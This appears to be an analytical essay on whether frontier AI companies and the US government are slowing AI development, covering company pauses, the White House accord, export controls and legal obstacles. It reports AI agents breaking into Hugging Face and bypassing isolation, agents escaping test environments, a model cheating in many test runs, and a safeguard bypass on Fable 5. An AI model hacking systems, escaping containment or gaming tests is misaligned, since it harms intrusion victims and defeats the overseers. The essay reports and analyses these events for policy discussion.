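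Amodei's statement that he would prefer a joint pause fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because joint restraint beats joint racing in both. Hassabis went further by saying he would probably support a pause if everyone else paused, which suggests a stag hunt. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to say that too, since it might persuade the others to stop. A company would provide better evidence by binding itself in advance to stop when its rivals do, or by keeping a promise it could break unnoticed.

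They also suggest that restraint could arrive suddenly. In the two-player example, raising both leaders' estimate of the risk from 5 to 25 percent changes nothing, but at 30 percent joint restraint becomes stable. Years of warnings with no visible effect are therefore weaker evidence of a coming race than they seem. They are still some evidence, because nobody knows where the real threshold is or whether any leader's estimate could reach it.

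None of these models gives the probability of a race. In a stag hunt, the same payoffs can lead to either a race or mutual restraint, so a forecaster has to estimate separately whether leaders see the situation as a stag hunt and whether they would trust each other if they did. Both estimates have to be based on how companies and governments behave.

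## Whether companies slow down when it costs them

The best evidence of how much a company fears its own technology is what it gives up because of that fear. For years, frontier companies mostly offered written promises. In the second half of 2026, two of them also stopped some of their work.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

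In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this promise would be very valuable, because if the second team gives up trying to overtake, the leader can be completely safe. But the promise is hard to apply. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard to say which will win the race.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement from April 26, omits the promise in OpenAI's charter to step aside. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company may not have formally withdrawn the promise.

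Besides ambition, a fear of concentrated power may also be a reason for dropping it. Altman has also written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes that would be reluctant to help a single rival win, even a careful one.

Companies may weaken other promises if a rival is careless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for models that could cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust the policy's requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025)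 reported that critics still objected to the clause.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. By February 2026 Anthropic was arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," it wrote in a new version of the policy, which Futurism quotes.

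That could well be true of a long pause by one company. But if every company adjusts to the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them, which is the result Anthropic was warning about. The clauses are also one-sided, because they let a company loosen its safeguards when a rival does but don't commit it to slow down when a rival does. In a stag hunt, a commitment to slow down when a rival does is the kind that would help.

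The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change again. In May 2026 the company described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it had imagined years earlier.

### OpenAI stops some training after a break-in

A few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. It had also found that Astra, a different model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with a significant number of research projects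 involving Astra or hacking, until they could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

For a company short of chips, these are substantial sacrifices. OpenAI insisted that they weren't simply a reaction to the break-in, but the timing suggests it mattered. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the first attacks.

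The slowdown did not last long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for Astra's release rather than withholding the model. It launched a personal assistant and other products on September 29, and its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized for hacking, on November 5. By early December, the company had also released GPT-6.2 Astra.

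In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, OpenAI also named four outside organizations that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which partly address Karpf's worry that evaluators will want jobs at the companies they evaluate.

### Anthropic's six weeks

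Anthropic's delay is more interesting because, according to Amodei, no accident caused it. On November 30 he announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will use the time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. If Anthropic isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

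The company made several other changes:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Some launches slipped as a result.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior people working on capabilities.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models.
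- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei calls only the 14-day wait an experiment, and he says it may grow longer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the staff who moved earlier are to stay in safety work indefinitely.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that Anthropic didn't pause its smaller-scale research, which will let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Researchers can test ideas on small models while they wait, then use the best ideas in the big training run. The delay to the next model could therefore be shorter than six weeks, but Amodei doesn't say by how much.

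Outsiders also can't tell what Anthropic would have done otherwise. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether the pause was just part of the normal training cycle. A company that has recently finished pretraining some models may want its chips for reinforcement learning anyway. Anthropic did release a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably blow the whistle. The transfer of senior staff is harder to explain as routine, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have moved less important people.

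If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year ago, by giving up six weeks the company loses as much progress as it made in twelve weeks then. But six weeks is only about 6 to 12 percent of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

In February, Anthropic argued that pausing alone could be harmful, but in November it delayed alone. These positions are compatible if a company can wait only until its rivals catch up. Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. That promise depends on the judgment of people at Anthropic, who would have a lot to lose by changing their minds.

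Mowshowitz (2026), who follows Anthropic closely, credits the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* with doing good things at substantial cost but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. His example from October is Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI bill, which would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than no bill. In November Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Either the criticism changed Anthropic's position, or the company had lobbied for less strict rules than Amodei called for in his essays.

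### Google, xAI and Meta

The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI supported a slowdown in September, but neither company appears to have delayed a model since. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini, its main AI model, a day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on self-improvement. Google was advertising what Amodei wanted to slow down, though that doesn't prove it was careless.

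xAI's Grok 4.7 is on the market too. In early December the security company Gray Swan found that it cheated in 50.9 percent of test runs across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Musk has warned about AI for years, so his company's record is a reminder that a chief executive's fear doesn't necessarily produce a careful product.

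Meta expanded quickly. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half. Meta and xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia in signing the White House accord, but the accord did not require any delay.

The two companies that gave something up also have the most public failures and critics on safety. This could mean that pressure works, or that other companies won't give anything up until they have an accident of their own.

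### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's finances would make a longer delay difficult. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. It had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. The larger problem is that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter revenue, the company would need about 13 years to bring in that much.

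Anthropic can meet those commitments only by growing, and it grows largely by selling better models. Its revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third. If revenue kept growing at that rate and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue in each later quarter would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models and make up some of the time. A year's delay would be far more damaging, and Anthropic would have to keep paying for the chips.

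Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, the largest on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Curry (2026), in *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*, reports that OpenAI ruled out a 2026 offering because of safety concerns, which potentially gave Anthropic more room for its own. Staying private could make restraint easier, because a private company has no public share price to fall when it delays a model. But OpenAI still depends on investors. Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. People who invest at that valuation expect a great deal of growth.

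### Why the shares went up

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45 on the day it announced its delay. This is good evidence against the fear that any delay will cause a company's shares to collapse, and an executive who wants to spend six weeks on safety can now cite it.

The share price doesn't show that restraint is free, because investors learned more that day than the date of a training run. Nolan reports that rumors about Anthropic using AI to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend and alarmed people about internet security. Amodei's statement that no incident had caused the delay may have reassured investors. Investors may also have expected safer models to sell better, or new laws to hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so large swings were likely anyway.

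In September, by contrast, AI stocks fell after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Martin treats the market's reaction as a strong incentive not to slow down, and notes that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027. One explanation for the difference is that investors accept one company being careful for a few weeks, but not the whole industry buying fewer chips and releasing fewer models. If so, investors are much more tolerant of level 1 than of level 2. Two trading episodes can't establish that, but they give no reason to think that a real agreement to slow down would raise share prices.

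What a company loses by holding back will become clearer when it delays a model, a rival releases a better one, and customers have to decide whether to wait. Anthropic hasn't faced that situation yet.

### Employees who leave and employees who stay

Unlike shareholders, who can only sell their shares, researchers can refuse to build the next model. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who shares some of his fears and puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, stayed at Anthropic to lead its alignment science. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

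On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Frontier companies depend on a fairly small number of very skilled people, so enough resignations could slow them down without any law. Amodei's account of hiring supports this, since he says companies take more interest in a safety practice once they start losing recruits over it.

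The argument for staying is that someone has to notice when a company breaks its promises. The reader who trusted a whistleblower to expose a fake pause assumed that Anthropic still employed people willing to do so. If those people leave, colleagues who worry less will make the next decision about an ambiguous warning sign, which is how OpenBrain gets into trouble in *AI 2027*. A few resignations by well-known people probably help, because they draw attention. If most of the cautious staff left, the company might slow down, but it would also become more dangerous.

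Most of the employees who have taken a public position haven't asked their own employers to stop first. More than 1,300 of them signed a July letter to the US government that made no such request. That suggests many of them accept the companies' view that one company can't do much alone, though signing a letter is also much easier than quitting.

Anthropic also faces pressure from former allies. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced its delay and its 14-day wait. It had presumably decided to delay before the protest, since pretraining was due to start in November,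 but months of criticism from people it wanted to hire may well have contributed to the decision.

### The antitrust obstacle

Even companies that trusted each other could have trouble agreeing to slow down, because an American law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Executives who make one can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

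AI companies that agree to slow down for safety may still violate antitrust law. In the 1970s a professional society of engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978. It held that judges can't decide antitrust cases by asking whether competition itself is good or bad, and that such arguments belong in Congress. An agreement among AI companies to cap their models' capabilities would rest on a similar argument, that competition makes the product dangerous. A court might treat it more leniently than a ban on price competition, but there is no guarantee.

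The law leaves the companies several options:

- **Delaying alone.** A company can slow down by itself, and a rival can see this and do the same, as long as they haven't agreed to.
- **Lobbying together.** Companies can jointly ask Congress for a law that limits all of them.
- **Sharing safety standards.** An agreement about how to test models is easier to defend than one about how good the models may be.
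- **Asking first.** The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Its answer doesn't stop customers from suing.
- **Getting an exemption.** Congress can exempt an agreement, and the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defense whose members then have a defense against antitrust claims.

Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to level 2. The federal government can remove it, but an administration that regards the warnings as a hoax has little reason to. The law is still a poor excuse for doing nothing, since any company can legally match Anthropic's six weeks on its own. A company would also give better evidence that it wants a limit by formally asking the Justice Department to review a proposed one than by publishing another essay, because it would have to say exactly what it was willing to accept.

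### Level 1, for a few weeks at a time

| What the company did | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | 1 | It chose to wait while its rivals carried on |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 1 | It also chose to wait, though only after a break-in |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research | 1, barely | The wait is short, and older models can do much of the work |
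| Anthropic moves over 100 staff to safety | Unclear | This probably slows the next model, but nobody knows by how much |
| Both companies admit embedded evaluators | 0 | Evaluators make cheating easier to catch but don't delay a model |

The record supports only level 1. Both companies gave up time they could have used to get ahead, but every delay so far has been short, and the company has decided for itself when to end it. No frontier company has yet accepted a limit that a rival or an outsider could enforce.

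A company can reach level 1 and still be racing. Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and he judges how long a delay is by comparing it with the gap between competitors. Anthropic is therefore still racing, though a little more slowly than it could, because its rivals largely set its speed.

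## What the White House, the intelligence agencies and Congress do

The companies say they need the government's help to slow down together. The Trump administration has promoted faster AI development for almost two years, but in June 2026 it forced two of Anthropic's best models off the market in a single evening.

### Why the president refuses to slow down

In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight and told agencies to write a plan for American dominance in AI, as Garekar recounts. They published it that July as *Winning the Race*. Its first aim was to remove regulatory barriers, promote open models and give developers more access to computing power, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 left companies free to decide whether the government should review their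 new models. It also directed agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of military and other federal systems, according to ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order* (2026).

When the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September, Trump gave several reasons for refusing. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On a call with Jensen Huang he said that robots would not take over the world. He wrote that the country needed no safeguard except a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also called the warnings "a sick conspiracy" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*).

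A frightening accident could overcome Trump's disbelief, but it might also strengthen his argument about China by convincing him that AI is powerful and that America has to have it first. It is unclear from his public remarks which reason matters more to him.

He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That question undermines the argument of his adviser David Sacks, who thinks the companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. If regulation would ruin the companies, their asking for it is evidence that they are sincere.

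Vice President Vance has been less dismissive. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, said he didn't know, because China might carry on and end up in control. By September 2026 he sounded more suspicious of the people giving the warnings. He said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging for regulation, and compared their request to a Trojan horse (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He added that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but that Americans shouldn't be scared.

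Vance's answer to Douthat fits a stag hunt better than Trump's statements do. Someone who refuses to pause because China might keep going could change his mind if he could check what China was doing. But Vance didn't say he would pause if China did.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

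On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every older, weaker model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government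 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to all frontier companies would essentially halt their new releases.

Congress has never passed a law for recalling unsafe AI, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
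- A regulation lets the department require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick stretched the definitions of both "controlled technology" and "export." The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it doesn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

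Anthropic disagreed but obeyed within hours. So a president can quickly stop the sale of a model even on doubtful legal grounds, at least if the company would rather negotiate than fight.

The two sides settled in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before release.

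The order restricted who could use two finished models but didn't forbid Anthropic to train another. For two weeks, it kept the company's foreign employees from using the models. Because Anthropic relies on its own AI to build the next generation, that could slow research as well as sales. The government could use the same power as a crude limit on development, but it doesn't seem to have wanted to in June, since it restored access for Anthropic's employees before it did for the public.

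The government's motives are also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon in February. But on June 26 another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. This suggests that officials were worried about hacking by more than one company's models.

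Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but warned about "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". With a written rule, every company would know in advance which dangers would stop a release. After June, a company could reasonably conclude that it had to avoid alarming officials, whether or not its models were safe. Trump seems to prefer relying on his own judgment. In September he boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things, and insisted that AI needed no guardrails other than a smart president.

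### The White House accord

By September, AI agents had broken out of test environments at several companies. The administration responded much more gently than it had in June. On September 29, Trump and six industry leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text. The industry signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

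They agreed on four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
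3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Several of these practices were already in place at the companies but hadn't always worked. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

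Most usefully, the first layer covers training, so a company may catch a problem before it has a finished model to sell. But none of the four layers requires a company to stop training while it fixes the problem, and the company chooses its own auditor.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its signers said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

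The accord could still matter indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when a company broke a public promise. The FTC might therefore have a case against a company that signed the accord and never appointed an auditor. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and rivals could use these meetings, which the president has approved, to discuss pacing. But officials can also cite the accord as a reason not to pass a law, and so far that has been their most common use of it.

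### The Pentagon as a customer

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI from companies it might one day want to restrain. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He also wanted the department's AI contracts to permit any lawful use.

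Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to supply the department with models for classified networks.

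The dispute was about how the military may use AI, and Anthropic could have given in without training its next model any faster. But other companies saw the government punish a supplier for insisting on a safeguard and then turn to its competitor. If they expect the same treatment for delaying a model the Pentagon wants, they have another reason not to delay.

Defense officials take some of the technical problems seriously. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood, which makes the models hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a program on interpreting and controlling them. Late in 2025, Congress also told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

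A commander who fears that a system will disobey has good reason to fund this research and to keep the system away from weapons until it can be trusted to obey. But that fear isn't a reason to stop a company from building a more capable system, especially if the commander expects China to have one soon. Military caution may therefore greatly delay the armed forces' use of AI while barely slowing its development.

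### What 111 national security practitioners think

Intelligence agencies keep most of their assessments secret, so their views on losing control of AI are hard to find out. The best public substitute is a survey in which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, questioned 111 people with national security experience. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and admirals, former senior directors from the National Security Council and people now serving in government. Of the 111, 93 percent had worked on AI policy in some way (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

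The survey had 70 questions, on subjects such as military AI, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) gives these results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | The median best guess was 2032, and the median respondent was 90 percent confident of it by 2040 |
| AI beyond human control, with no way to regain it | 33 percent expected this within 10 years |
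| An AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050 | 40 percent gave it at least a 5 percent chance |
| Whether the risk is acceptable | 61 percent put it at or above the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI |
| The main threats | 72 percent put adversaries' misuse of AI among the top three |

The 61 percent figure matters most for the forecast. Most of these practitioners think the risk is high enough that they would question the race, yet the race continues. That is close to racing "despite knowing the risks", although few of the respondents have the power to stop it.

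The figure includes people who put the risk exactly at their limit, and that limit can be very low. The 111 respondents weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. At the launch, the lead author said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but only a third of them expected that.

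But the survey probably understates how worried these people are now. It ran from April 30 to July 15, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its lead author thinks the summer's incidents would have changed the answers.

The Institute for Security and Technology found that 93 percent of the 42 people who answered its cybersecurity questions wanted regulation to be mandatory. But few practitioners have called for rules in public. Serving officials can't easily contradict the president, and former ones may want to work for the government or its contractors again. If Trump changed his mind, plenty of people in national security would be ready to help him restrain AI. But their silence is a serious problem if he won't change his mind without a warning from inside the government.

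Respondents also complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and cannot independently evaluate what companies tell them. The June order is consistent with that complaint, because the government acted on one company's report about another company's model, then needed the second company's help to work out how serious the problem was.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has passed no law limiting how capable an AI model may be or how quickly a company may build it. Its main AI laws are much narrower. For example, a 2025 act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

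Congress has also declined to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, credits California, New York and Illinois with transparency laws, which he sees as a way to collect evidence for stricter rules later. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

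The proposals before Congress differ in how much they would slow development. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop development until a new department had written rules. A 2025 bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most advanced models for government testing before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block a model's deployment if outside tests showed unacceptable risks. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes.

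Testing before release would make companies more careful, but it could miss the most dangerous period. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain before the public can use it, so a law that applies only to models on sale would not have stopped the company. That is probably why Amodei's November outline also covered training and internal use.

### The new Congress

AI was a major issue in the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. According to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht had expected AI to be a fairly quiet issue in the campaign because politicians didn't yet know what to ask for. He thought they would take it up in 2027, once they had seen how much voters cared, and he may still be right about that.

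From January, Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote and which executives and officials have to testify. They can investigate the June order and demand documents from the companies. They can't make law on their own, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Hawley's support shows that some Republicans would back a bill to restrain AI, but overriding a veto would take a third of the party.

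Congress's most likely way around a veto is to attach AI rules to a bill the president badly wants, such as the annual defense authorization. This works best for modest rules. Trump might accept mandatory testing for cyber and biological weapons, since his own officials already ask for early access to models. He is much less likely to accept a cap on capabilities, and congressional leaders would have to decide whether to delay the military's budget to get one.

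Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. If the *AI 2027* forecasters are right, AI will probably outperform top human experts before then, and the United States can limit AI in time only if he consents or his own party defies him. If progress is slower, as other experts expect, his opposition matters far less than what voters and later presidents learn in the meantime.

If Congress replaces the states' rules with a single federal law, as some companies want, a weak law could also leave developers freer than they are now.

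### The FTC inquiry and the lawsuit

The FTC can act without Congress. It began an inquiry during the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Axios reported that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

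If the FTC finds that a company misled its customers about safety, it can sue or negotiate a settlement. Its settlements often last 20 years, require outside audits and expose the company to fines if it breaks the terms. The agency has also made companies destroy AI models. In 2021, for example, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from its users' pictures.

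Such powers could make a company much more careful, but they don't fit the problem very well. The FTC has to show that a company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, and a model still in training has no customers. It would also have to handle companies one at a time. Its chairman sits on Trump's AI task force, so the inquiry is unlikely to go further than Trump wants, and Trump openly dislikes Amodei.

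On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits base their case on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the company leaders' own warnings, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

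If the nonprofits won, five of the most important developers would face binding limits without any action by Congress or the president, which would reach level 3. This is very unlikely. California's main unfair competition statute requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, and most of the harm the nonprofits fear lies in the future. A judge would also have to be willing to halt one of the country's largest industries, and a higher court could suspend the ruling during an appeal.

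The suit could still reveal internal documents about what the companies knew. But if a chief executive's public warnings become evidence against his company, its lawyers will advise him to give fewer, and the public will know less about what the people building AI believe.

### Racing and braking for the same reason

The American government is racing to develop more powerful AI, and the limits it imposes are mainly on release. Officials have treated a better American model as an advantage and the spread of a dangerous one as a threat to national security. Someone who wanted above all to beat China would both speed up development and restrict release, so the June order is more consistent with Trump's policy than it first appears.

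A government that restricts release without restricting development could even make the situation more like *AI 2027*. The company would use its best model internally for research and show it only to a few officials and trusted partners, so outsiders would have less chance to find its faults. A company that can't sell its model also earns less money to train the next one, which partly offsets this effect. Eighteen days was too short for the lost revenue to matter much, but a year would be long enough.

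The June order does show that the government can act quickly, contrary to the usual excuse for inaction. Lutnick acted three days after the release, using an old law, but he lacked a reason to limit training. The summer's break-ins offered an obvious one, but the administration responded with a voluntary accord, a consumer protection inquiry and a task force. None of these limits development, so the federal government remains at level 0.

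Trump's officials moved fastest when they could describe the danger as a weapon that a foreigner might use, and they will probably do so again. It is much less certain that they would act as quickly against a model that nobody was misusing but that could not be trusted, which is the danger the forecast depends on.

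## Whether the United States and China can agree or deter each other

People who refuse to slow down, including Trump and Vance, usually cite China. They assume that China's leaders are trying to build superintelligence first, or at least that China would build it if America stopped, and that no agreement could prevent this.

### Whether China's leaders want superintelligence

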